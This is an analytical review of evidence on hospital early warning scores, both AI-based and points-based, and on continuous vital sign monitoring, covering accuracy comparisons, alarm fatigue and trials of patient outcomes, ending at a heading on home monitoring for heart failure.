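*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 adult ward stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System from March 2019 to November 2023. In 4.6% of stays, the patient died on the ward or moved directly from it to intensive care. An alert counted as true if either happened within the next 24 hours.

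Three of the scores are commercial and use AI: eCART (version 5), the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, from Epic, a large US vendor of hospital record systems. The others are public points scores, namely the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), its revision NEWS2, and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). NEWS has standard thresholds of 5 for moderate risk and 7 for high risk. For each of the other scores, the researchers chose two thresholds, one with the sensitivity closest to that of a NEWS of 5 and one with the specificity closest to that of a NEWS of 7.

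| Score | AUROC | PPV, moderate risk | Stays with a moderate-risk alert | PPV, high risk | Median warning time, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 20.3% | 23.3% | 11 h |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 29.5% | 15.8% | 6 h |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 31.8% | 19.1% | 8 h |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 0 h |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 33.5% | 14.5% | 1 h |
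| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 36.3% | 16.9% | 5 h |

The paper's summary box lists an AUROC of 0.831 for NEWS, which is the figure for NEWS2 in its results, but the difference is too small to matter. When a score missed an event, the warning time is counted as zero hours.

eCART was clearly the most accurate, yet about 83% of its moderate-risk alerts were false. The published figures imply that deterioration followed only about 1.1% of observations, or 110 in every 10,000. At the moderate threshold, eCART flagged 330 of those 10,000 observations and was right about 57. NEWS flagged 600 to find the same number. If deterioration had followed 10% of observations, eCART's PPV would have been about 67% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

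AUROC was also a poor guide to which score would produce the fewest false alerts. MEWS had the lowest AUROC, but at the high-risk threshold its PPV was slightly higher than those of NEWS2, the Rothman Index and the Epic index. NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, had a higher AUROC and PPV than the Epic index.

The positives also clustered in the same patients. eCART scores exceeded the moderate threshold in 3.3% of observations and at some point in 20.3% of stays. If positives were independent, a stay with 50 observations would have an 81% chance of including at least one.

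These results call for some caution because Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from eCART patents, and because clinicians could see the Epic and Rothman scores during care, while the researchers calculated the other four afterwards. If an alert prompted early treatment that kept a patient out of intensive care, the study would count that alert as false. Results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which makes a large distortion less likely. Edelson and colleagues also acknowledge that the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS in two of three earlier studies, and that nobody knows how many of the flagged patients staff were already worried about.

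A later comparison, also by a team with a stake in eCART, ranked the scores in the same order but found lower accuracy. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested the score on 1.77 million stays at 21 hospitals in four US states. eCART's AUROC was 0.834, against 0.766 for NEWS and 0.704 for MEWS. PPV at the moderate threshold was 9.0% for eCART and 5.4% for NEWS. eCART's AUROC was almost the same, at 0.828, when the software calculated the score live for another 205,946 stays.

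Part of the gap between 0.895 and 0.834 may come from method, because Edelson and colleagues repeatedly drew one random observation per stay and note that using every observation gives lower AUROCs. A hospital therefore cannot choose between two products by comparing AUROCs from separate papers. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (2026), an overview of reviews, gives a usual AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.80 for scores such as NEWS and MEWS outside intensive care.

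Some researchers now start by setting the number of alerts instead. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) compares scores at the same number of alarms per bed per day, by how many of the observations before an arrest each one flags. It also reports the number needed to evaluate, which is the total number of alerts per true alert, or 1 divided by PPV. For eCART's moderate threshold at Yale, this would be about six.

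*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that clinicians agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, so it can alert up to 120 times a day. An alert rate of 5% means six alerts a day, and at a PPV of 20% about five of them need no action. If staff will accept only two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be worth acting on, the alert rate cannot exceed 1.7% and PPV must be at least 33%. An alert budget is a more useful target than an AUROC because staff time limits how many alerts a unit can handle.

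### How many alarms do monitors produce?

Bedside monitors produce far more alerts than early warning scores do. The best-known count is in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), which covers every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms that month. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an audible alarm about every four minutes.

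Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. Movement such as toothbrushing could look like a dangerous rhythm on most ECG leads while another lead showed a normal heartbeat. One patient accounted for 45% of the 12,671 alarms because the monitor kept missing heartbeats that were faint on some leads but clear on another. Drew and colleagues also describe a patient with a persistent irregular rhythm whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

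A correct alarm may still need no response. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed care at a children's hospital. They counted an alarm as valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and as actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 75.6% of alarms about patients' conditions were valid and 12.9% were actionable. On the general ward, the figures were 38.9% and 1.0%. Removing every invalid alarm would therefore still have left the ward with about 38 alarms that needed no action for every one that did.

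Newer counts are still high:

- *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (2024) reports averages of about 123 alarms per bed per day in ordinary intensive care units and 142 to 157 in temporary COVID-19 units. Only 11 to 16 of these were the most urgent, red type.
- Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments in two months. About 85% were technical, for example from loose electrodes.
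- *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms from oximeters in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less.

These numbers can't be read as a trend, because each study counted different things. The San Francisco figure, for example, rises from 187 to about 1,250 alarms per occupied bed per day when silent alarms are included. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable, so the older finding that most alarms need no response still holds.

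### Thresholds that include duration

The delay before an alert can be shorter for more severe readings. In the Kenyan unit, a 30-second delay would have silenced most alarms.

In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026) tested duration rules on recordings from 98 patients just discharged from a Copenhagen hospital. The rules triggered an alert when oxygen saturation stayed at or below 92% for an hour, 88% for ten minutes, 85% for five minutes or 80% for one minute. Other vital signs had similar rules, and an alert could repeat after ten minutes if the problem continued. The median number of alerts per patient per day was 74 with no filtering, 67 after artefact removal and 5 with the duration rules added.

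The rules also removed alerts before real events. Three patients had a serious adverse event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before these events, unfiltered monitoring would have produced 17, 22 and 34 alerts. The rules would have reduced these to 0, 3 and 8, leaving one patient without an alert in that period. Three events are too few to estimate sensitivity.

Long abnormal episodes are common even in patients who recover well. Guldager, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Vital signs during complication-free recovery after major surgery*, studied 277 patients who had no complications within 30 days. Each patient's longest episode of oxygen saturation below 88% had a median length of 9 minutes, and in a quarter of patients it lasted 31 minutes or more. A rule that alerts after ten minutes below 88% would therefore alert at least once for almost half of these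 patients. The researchers write that a 45-minute rule would also alert for half of them, but by their figures the share is below a quarter. Patients who developed complications had the same median of 9 minutes, so this measure barely separated the two groups.

In *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds*, Aagaard, Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched for better vital sign limits in data from up to 1,077 Danish hospital patients. Of these patients, 30% had a serious adverse event within 30 days. Limits based on NEWS had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.50 for predicting any such event, which is no better than guessing. The best combinations of limit and duration reached only 0.51.

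Predictions of specific types of event looked better. A heart rate above 104 for at least 36 minutes predicted respiratory events during monitoring with an AUROC of 0.82. But Aagaard and colleagues evaluated 6,456 thresholds for specific types of event, often with few events, and measured the best ones on the same data they had used to find them, so some of these results will probably be weaker in new patients. The main analysis was a hard test for a bedside alarm because it included events that occurred weeks after monitoring ended.

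Another approach is to choose settings that produce a manageable number of alerts. In a pilot with 250 adults recovering from major surgery, researchers first monitored 100 patients without showing the readings to staff. They modelled the alerts that different limits and delays would produce, aimed for about three per patient per day and found settings that gave 2.3. They then randomly assigned the other 150 patients to monitoring with or without alerts to nurses. The nurses considered 82% of the alerts useful, but that doesn't show whether acting on them helped patients.

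The pilot is encouraging because it shows that most alerts on a ward can be worth a nurse's attention. But at 2.3 alerts per patient a day, a 25-bed ward would still receive about 58 a day, or one every 25 minutes.

### Personal baselines, snoozing and tiers

Patient-specific baselines compare readings with what is normal for that person. They would suit the San Francisco patient with the fast, irregular heartbeat. Sigvardt and colleagues cite a study of 60 surgical patients in which adaptive thresholds reduced false alerts without losing sensitivity, and another in which adaptive delays removed 73% of irrelevant alerts. It is hard to decide when the baseline should change. If software updates it continuously, a slow decline can become part of the baseline. If staff set it by hand, they need time and authority, and at the children's hospital nurses needed a physician's order to change a limit.

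Snoozing suppresses repeat alerts for a patient after the first one. DIHI, the health innovation institute at Duke University, reported in April 2026 on a model that recalculates the risk of deterioration every 20 minutes and pages a nurse on a specialist response team if the risk is high. A patient who stayed above the threshold for six hours could trigger 18 pages. Duke therefore blocks further pages about a patient for six hours after the first. It originally blocked them for four hours, but extended the period after feedback from the nurses. The team at Duke University Hospital now receives 8.7 pages a day. An earlier Duke system that used NEWS caused "significant" alarm fatigue among ward nurses.

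A snooze reduces interruptions but does not make the first alert more accurate. It can also hide a sudden, serious decline in the patient's condition during the six hours. Letting a large rise in risk override the snooze would be a sensible safeguard.

Tiered alerts match the response to the level of risk. A moderate alert might prompt an extra set of vital signs, while a high-risk alert calls the rapid response team. Duke plans to set medium, high and critical thresholds at one of its other hospitals according to how many patients the nurses there can assess. In the Yale data, moving from eCART's moderate to its high threshold raised PPV from 17.3% to 23.3% but cut sensitivity from 52.2% to 42.5%. Using both tiers can catch some of the patients the higher threshold misses without calling a team for every alert.

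### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means that staff respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after hearing many that needed no action. Drew and colleagues describe a death in a US hospital that the press reported in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

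Bonafide and colleagues measured the effect in 40 video sessions with 36 nurses. For each potentially serious alarm that occurred when no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to check on the patient and counted how many of that patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. The table gives the response times from their statistical model.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
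|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min |

On the ward, the increase in response time at the highest alarm level came from the slowest responses. The observed median at that level was 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes at the lowest level, but a quarter of responses took more than 57 minutes.

The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, so it cannot show that the earlier alarms caused the delays. A nurse who has just checked a restless child five times may also have good reason to wait before checking again.

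A larger study from the same hospital in 2017 supports both explanations. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, which suggests fatigue. But nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for others. According to a summary by the hospital, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), the average response to actionable alarms was under one minute. Nurses seem to have judged mostly well which alarms mattered.

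Staff in the Swedish emergency departments showed a similar difference, confirming the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. At the rates Johansson and colleagues report, 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for less severe ones. But confirming an alarm only means pressing a button, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were true.

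Alarm fatigue can also lead staff to stop using a system. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors in hospitals. Effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. In some cases, staff had turned the alarms off or avoided using them because the workload had previously proved unsustainable.

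## Do faster warnings improve outcomes for patients?

Faster warnings have probably saved lives in some hospitals, but most of the evidence concerns something more modest. People who say that monitoring "works" may be making any of three claims:

1. The system finds abnormalities sooner than routine checks do.
2. Staff act sooner because of it.
3. Patients do better, meaning that fewer die, become disabled or have complications.

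A faster warning improves a patient's outcome only if it leads to a faster response and that response helps. A monitor may report low oxygen saturation at 02:16 when the nurse is busy until 03:00. Even if the nurse comes at 02:20, the patient might have recovered without help. In *From perception to response*, Dong and Yang (2026) reviewed 32 studies of wearable monitors on hospital wards and found much more evidence on detection than on response or outcomes.

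### Finding abnormalities sooner

Strong evidence supports the first claim. In one study that Dong and Yang cite, continuous monitoring recorded oxygen saturation below 92% in 98% of patients after abdominal surgery, while nurses' routine observations recorded it in 16%. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) describes research at the Cleveland Clinic in which nurses who took measurements every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes where saturation stayed below 90% for a full hour.

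A check every four hours should catch about one in four hour-long episodes, but nurses caught fewer than one in ten, so the gap between checks does not fully explain the missed episodes. Waking a patient to take a measurement may be part of the reason, because the patient then breathes more deeply and the saturation rises.

Finding more abnormalities does not necessarily show which patients are in danger. If 98% of patients have low readings, a low reading is little help in predicting who will have complications. Jensen, Eriksen and colleagues write in *Time to detection of serious adverse events by continuous vital sign monitoring* that severe deviations are "to some extent" related to later serious adverse events.

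### Acting sooner

Researchers have rarely measured how quickly staff respond, partly because nurses don't record much of what they do. For example, a nurse may correct a drowsy patient's low oxygen saturation within a minute by sitting the patient up and asking for a few deep breaths, and never chart it.

In the surgical pilot where nurses found 82% of alerts useful, patients whose nurses received alerts had 49 interventions, mostly extra oxygen, compared with 30 in the group without alerts. Time with abnormal vital signs was 28% shorter on average with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 53% shorter to 10% longer. Nurses received only 0.45 alerts per patient per day, probably because they could change the limits. At that rate, a 25-bed ward would get about 11 alerts a day, far fewer than expected from the planned settings.

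Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four New York wards. Software generated alerts for all of them, but staff received the alerts for only some. Staff who received alerts were 43% more likely to escalate care. The study was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

A London trial called WARD-AMS tests the second claim most directly. In *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, Syan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) explain that 200 patients on two surgical wards wore monitors, and that staff could see the readings and alarms for a randomly chosen half. The trial measures the time from a patient's first serious deviation in vital signs to the first staff response. This averaged 154 minutes in an earlier pilot, and the researchers hoped to reduce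 it to 60. They finished recruiting by December 2025 and planned to submit results by mid-2026.

The choice of outcome favours the alarms. A response can be a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to a higher level of care, an order for new treatment, or a nurse's log entry acknowledging the alarm. Staff cannot acknowledge an alarm they never receive, so this last response, the quickest and easiest, is possible only in the alarm group. Time to treatment, an exploratory outcome in the protocol, will be a fairer test, but its result will be imprecise because the researchers expected only about 30 patients to have an alarm they could analyse.

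### The Wake Forest trial

Khanna and colleagues ran one of the largest randomised trials of continuous monitoring on ordinary wards, at Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center in North Carolina. From October 2020 to October 2021, patients on two surgical wards, each with about 25 beds, wore a ViSi Mobile wrist monitor that recorded oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and an ECG. Nurses on both wards also took vital signs every four hours.

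On one ward, nurses could see the monitor's readings and received alerts when saturation fell below 90%, heart rate rose above 110 or mean blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg. Alerts went to a central station and the nurses' phones, and then to other nurses and the unit manager if nobody dealt with them. On the other ward, the team covered the screens and switched off the alarms, apart from a fail-safe for extreme readings. The wards swapped arrangements roughly every four weeks for a year.

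Alternating the wards was a sensible choice because each ward acts as its own comparison, so lasting differences between the two largely cancel out, as do seasonal changes. It also means that no nurse has to work with alerts for some patients and without them for others at the same time. The weakness is that nurses who have spent four weeks responding to alerts may watch patients more closely for the next four. This carry-over would make the alerts look less useful than they are.

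The trial included 3,791 patients, but the protocol restricted the analysis to those at higher risk. These patients were at least 65, or at least 45 with a cardiovascular risk factor such as diabetes. After further exclusions, 798 patients remained.

| Outcome | With alerts (404 patients) | Without alerts (394 patients) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation below 90%, median per 48 hours | 70.8 min | 103.5 min | 0.86 (0.78–0.95) |
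| Heart rate above 110, median per 48 hours | 66.0 min | 72.6 min | 0.96 (0.87–1.05) |
| Mean blood pressure below 65, median per 48 hours | 0 min | 0 min | 0.94 (0.87–1.01) |
| New oxygen therapy | 224 | 214 | 1.01 (0.92–1.15) |
| Rapid response call | 33 | 44 | 0.73 (0.49–1.11) |
| Transfer to intensive care | 21 | 31 | 0.69 (0.41–1.17) |
| Death in hospital | 4 | 7 | 0.52 (0.36–1.03) |

Only the result for oxygen saturation is clear. The trial had three primary outcomes, which raises the risk of a chance finding, but the result (P = 0.002) would remain significant even after a strict correction for three tests. The improvement was small. The median patient had low saturation for 3.6% of the 48 hours without alerts and 2.5% with alerts. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether 30 fewer minutes of low saturation over two days makes a difference to patients.

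The trial also did not establish how the alerts produced this improvement. The researchers had planned to grade each nursing response, from no action to a rapid response call, but nurses documented too few of them. The team counted recorded treatments instead, and these hardly differed between the groups. (The paper's text and table give different figures for the share of patients with alerts who had any intervention, 79% and 61%, but in both the groups differ by no more than about a percentage point.) Khanna and colleagues suspect that nurses more often repositioned patients or encouraged them to breathe deeply. That is plausible, but relying on it makes the evidence for the second claim indirect.

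Some of the improvement may have come from better measurement. When a loose probe triggers an alert, a nurse reattaches it, but without alerts the false low readings can continue until the next round. The trial collected no data on signal quality, so its results cannot distinguish better breathing from better-fitting probes.

The blood pressure result is harder to interpret. The monitor estimates pressure from the time a pulse takes to travel through the arteries, and no outside group had validated its estimates. The paper gives the maximum average error as 5 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 8. Even after correction for the average error, about a third of readings would therefore be more than 8 mmHg out, so readings near the limit of 65 could easily fall on the wrong side of it. In any case, most patients spent almost no time below 65, so the alerts could not have reduced that time by much.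 They might help more on a ward where low blood pressure is common.

Another problem is that the statistical model for the vital signs adjusted for transfer to intensive care and death in hospital, as well as for age, sex and existing illness. Researchers normally adjust only for characteristics that patients had before randomisation, because the treatment cannot have changed those. Alerts might well change who goes to intensive care. If they help staff correct low oxygen early and so avoid some transfers, comparing only patients with the same transfer status hides part of the benefit. If they lead staff to transfer less sick patients, the transferred patients in the two groups are no longer alike, and the bias could go either way. With 52 transfers and 11 deaths among 798 patients, the effect on the main result is probably small, but the researchers could easily check by rerunning the model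 without those two terms.

Deaths, transfers and rapid response calls were all less frequent with alerts, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. If the true death rates were the observed 1.0% and 1.8%, a trial would need about 7,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For transfers to intensive care, it would need about 2,700. Khanna and colleagues similarly estimate that their trial needed at least ten times as many patients to test these outcomes.

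The paper concludes that larger trials should measure outcomes such as complications. Khanna went further in a press release, Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Continuous wearable monitoring reduces time with low oxygen after surgery, study finds* (2026), calling the technology "no longer experimental" and "ready for broader adoption", but also said there that the trial was not designed to test patient-centred outcomes. The release lists nearly 3,700 patients in the primary analysis, while the paper lists 798. The release also describes 14% less time with low saturation as a 14% lower risk of dangerous events.

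The trial shows that a hospital can run such a system for a year. But it did not establish how many complications the system prevents or how much nursing time it takes, and a hospital needs to know both when deciding whether to buy one.

### Other trials of continuous monitoring

Danish researchers found a similar pattern in a trial registered as Rigshospitalet's *Continuous Wireless Monitoring of Vital Signs and Automated Alerts*. They randomly assigned 400 patients recovering from major surgery to monitoring with or without alerts to staff. According to Dong and Yang, the alerts did not significantly reduce the main outcome, the total time with any severely abnormal vital sign. Time with oxygen saturation below 88% did fall, by an average of 47 minutes a day. In 28% of cases in the alert group, the records did not show that staff had acknowledged or responded to an alert.

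Khanna and colleagues suggest that the effect on oxygen saturation was larger in the Danish trial because its system used AI and displayed results clearly on phones. In both trials, the monitoring systems improved oxygen levels but had no clear effect on other vital signs, perhaps because low oxygen is the easiest problem for a nurse to correct alone. A fast heart rate may require blood tests, fluids and a doctor. University Hospital Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg's companion trial on medical wards, *Automated Alerts of Patient Deterioration vs. Routine Monitoring of High-risk Patients*, is listed as completed.

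Two Dutch trials measured outcomes that matter more directly to patients, but neither showed a benefit. *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* reports on SHEPHERD, which measured new disability three months after surgery. COVID-19 restrictions stopped the trial at 57% of its planned size. New disability occurred in 39.1% of 230 patients with continuous monitoring and 43.7% of 517 without. A simple calculation that ignores the grouping of patients by hospital gives a 95% confidence interval from 12 percentage points lower with monitoring to 3 points higher. All the monitored patients came from one hospital, so the difference may reflect that hospital's care.

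The other trial, *Enhancing discharge decision-making through continuous monitoring in an acute admission ward*, randomly assigned 400 patients to usual care with or without a wearable sensor. With the sensor, 33.2% of patients went home directly from the ward and then avoided death, readmission and emergency visits for 30 days, compared with 30.8% without it. The researchers stopped the trial early because a significant result had become unlikely. The trial was a weak test of fast data because doctors considered the sensor's continuous readings only once a day, if at all, during their rounds.

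Combined trial results do not show clearly whether faster warnings improve outcomes. A meta-analysis of randomised trials cited by Syan and colleagues found pooled odds ratios of 0.95 for death in hospital, 0.71 for major complications and 0.82 for admission to higher-level care, none of them statistically significant. Hospital stays were 2.12 days shorter on average, but the trials used different devices and alert limits, and the review did not compare how staff were supposed to respond.

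Studies without randomisation report much larger benefits. *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* compared 1,450 continuously monitored patients at a US hospital with 6,521 who had routine checks, using matching to make the groups similar. Its result implies 64% lower odds of death or transfer to intensive care with continuous monitoring. But patients counted as continuously monitored only if they had at least 12 hours on the device, which excluded from that group anyone who died or moved to intensive care sooner. If the comparison group still included such early events, routine checks would look worse than they are, and matching would not correct this.

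Simple tallies of study results are misleading because they give a before-and-after study at one hospital the same weight as a randomised trial. For example, in *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, 10 of the 13 studies that reported transfers to intensive care found a decrease. Of the 12 that reported deaths, five found better survival and seven found no significant change.

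A much larger trial, *Wireless Monitoring for Clinical Deterioration*, was still recruiting in Saudi Arabia in February 2026. King Abdullah International Medical Research Center plans to enroll 13,160 patients and measure deaths and cardiopulmonary failure. By the estimate above, the trial is large enough to detect an effect on deaths as large as the one Khanna and colleagues observed, if its patients die at a similar or higher rate.

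### Alerts to rapid response teams

The third claim has stronger evidence for alerts based on the patient record than for wearable monitors, though most of that evidence comes from non-randomised studies. The latest study is from New Jersey, where RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced in July that the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals had fallen from 23.1% to 18.6% after it introduced automatic alerts. Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published the study, which covered 23,132 high-risk patients, in *NEJM AI*.

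The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, a score of 60 or more triggers a red alert, and the health system sent alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

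A simple before-and-after study compares the same hospitals in two periods, so anything else that changed in between, such as the severity of the flu season, could explain the result. A staggered design, in which hospitals start using the alerts on different dates, reduces this problem. If deaths fall at each hospital soon after its own start date, a trend that affects all of them at once is an unlikely explanation. RWJBarnabas tested its system at one hospital and then introduced it rapidly at the other ten. The closer together the start dates are, the harder it is to distinguish the effect of the alerts from the effects of other changes during the same period.

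A staggered rollout also cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of other changes made at the same time. RWJBarnabas trained its staff as it introduced the alerts. Its chief medical officer, Andy Anderson, said the project showed the need to standardise the response teams and have a full team available day and night (Southwick, 2026, *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*). The health system was also completing its move to Epic's record software during the rollout. RWJBarnabas credits the programme as a whole, and one of the study's senior authors said that the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

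The effect also seems too large for the extra team calls alone to explain. The odds of death were 24% lower in the raw figures and 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risk. The adjusted figure still amounts to roughly one fewer death for every three or four additional stays with a team call, and response teams seem unlikely to save so many of the extra patients they reach. Earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway, or better teams, could account for some of the difference.

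A change in who counted as high-risk might also have contributed. If the study defined high risk by the score, and nurses recorded vital signs more often once the alerts began, more patients with a brief abnormality would have crossed the threshold. Including them would have lowered the high-risk group's death rate even if care had not changed. Deaths among all patients admitted to the wards would be a useful check, because the threshold does not affect who is counted in that group.

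The New Jersey result resembles an older one from Kaiser Permanente in California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied the staggered introduction of a predictive model at 19 hospitals. Specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely and contacted the hospital's response team when needed. The comparison group was patients from before the system was in use whose scores would have triggered an alert. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (confidence interval 10% to 22%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two large health systems with different scores have reported similar reductions. But both introduced the alerts together with an organised response, so the effect of the alerts alone is unclear.

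*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a regression discontinuity design, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the alert. It examined the Epic index on four general medicine units at one academic hospital, where alerts brought nurses and doctors together to discuss the patient. The Hospitalist gives the alert threshold as a score of 65. Patients who score just below 65 are much like those who score just above it, but only the higher scores trigger an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert. The risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. The study covered 9,938 patients, but the estimate applies only to those near the threshold.

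These studies differ on what counts as a good result. The regression-discontinuity study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey system was supposed to help through extra calls. If an alert brings a doctor to the bedside, staff may not need to call the response team, so the number of calls can fall even if the patient is no better off. Transfers to intensive care are just as ambiguous, because a transfer can mean that staff acted in time or too late. Deaths and lasting disability are much easier to interpret.

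### Randomised trials that found fewer deaths

Two randomised trials of warning scores have reported fewer deaths. *Mortality Reduction by Heart Rate Characteristic Monitoring in Very Low Birth Weight Neonates* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) describes the older trial, which included about 3,000 very small newborns at nine US intensive care units. Software monitored each baby's heart rate for reduced variability and brief slowing, which can precede infection, and produced a score that staff could see for half of the babies. In that half, 8.1% died, compared with 10.2% of the others, or about one fewer death for every 48 babies whose scores staff could see.

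The trial did not specify how clinicians should respond when the score rose. Its main outcome, days alive without a ventilator, did not improve significantly, and the evidence on deaths was also fairly weak, with a P value of 0.04. Neonatologists still have no agreed response to a rising score, as *The Honest Problem* noted.

The newer trial tested CONCERN, a score that uses nurses' records. Liu, a reviewer for the website JournalFeed, explains that it analyses the content of the records and their metadata, such as the time of each entry, and labels the patient green, yellow or red. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often, so the score can reflect that worry before the vital signs become clearly abnormal. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the score or not. In the units that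 used it, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Hospital stays were 11% shorter with the score.

Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter in the CONCERN trial, which is consistent with staff acting sooner. The trial is the best evidence that an early warning score can reduce deaths among adults on ordinary wards. But a 36% adjusted reduction in deaths is surprisingly large for a warning shown as a coloured label, and another health system should repeat the trial before hospitals count on a benefit of that size.

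Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom had an alert before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours. Quick confirmation may have saved lives, but clinicians may also confirm alerts faster when the diagnosis is obvious or the shift is quiet. Suchi Saria, who led the development of TREWS and founded a company that sells such systems, argues in NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care* that good results on stored data are only a starting point, and that much depends on whether doctors adopt a tool and whether it fits their work.

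### Why a modest score may still help

The Epic index was less accurate than NEWS in the Yale comparison, yet hospitals that used it report better outcomes. This is less of a contradiction than it seems. The number of deaths that alerts prevent depends on four quantities:

deaths prevented = alerts × PPV × share of true alerts that are news to staff × share of those patients whom earlier treatment saves

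The table gives an illustration. In both columns, earlier treatment saves one in ten of the deteriorating patients whom staff had not noticed.

| | Less accurate score | More accurate score |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PPV | 15% | 25% |
| True alerts | 150 | 250 |
| Share that staff had not noticed | 40% | 10% |
| Unnoticed patients found | 60 | 25 |
| Deaths prevented | 6 | 2.5 |

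The less accurate score prevents more than twice as many deaths because it finds patients whom staff had missed. A model can gain accuracy by identifying patients who are obviously very ill, but a doctor is usually already with them. Comparisons of accuracy therefore leave out a number hospitals need, the share of true alerts that give staff new information.

An alert can also help when staff are already worried. A junior nurse may hesitate to call a senior team at night, but an automatic alert goes to the team whether or not the nurse decides to call. In that case, much of the benefit comes from the rule that the team must respond, and a simple score such as NEWS might work just as well. A trial could test this by giving every ward the same training and response team, then randomly assigning wards to use alerts from either the AI score or NEWS.

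The formula omits a drawback of false alerts. With the less accurate score in the table, the team visits 850 patients who are not deteriorating, and some of those visits may delay help for someone who is. The evidence for early warning scores as a group is correspondingly mixed. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* describes one meta-analysis that found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals introduced the scores, but that meta-analysis relied mostly on non-randomised studies, and other reviews found inconsistent effects.

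### Heart failure at home

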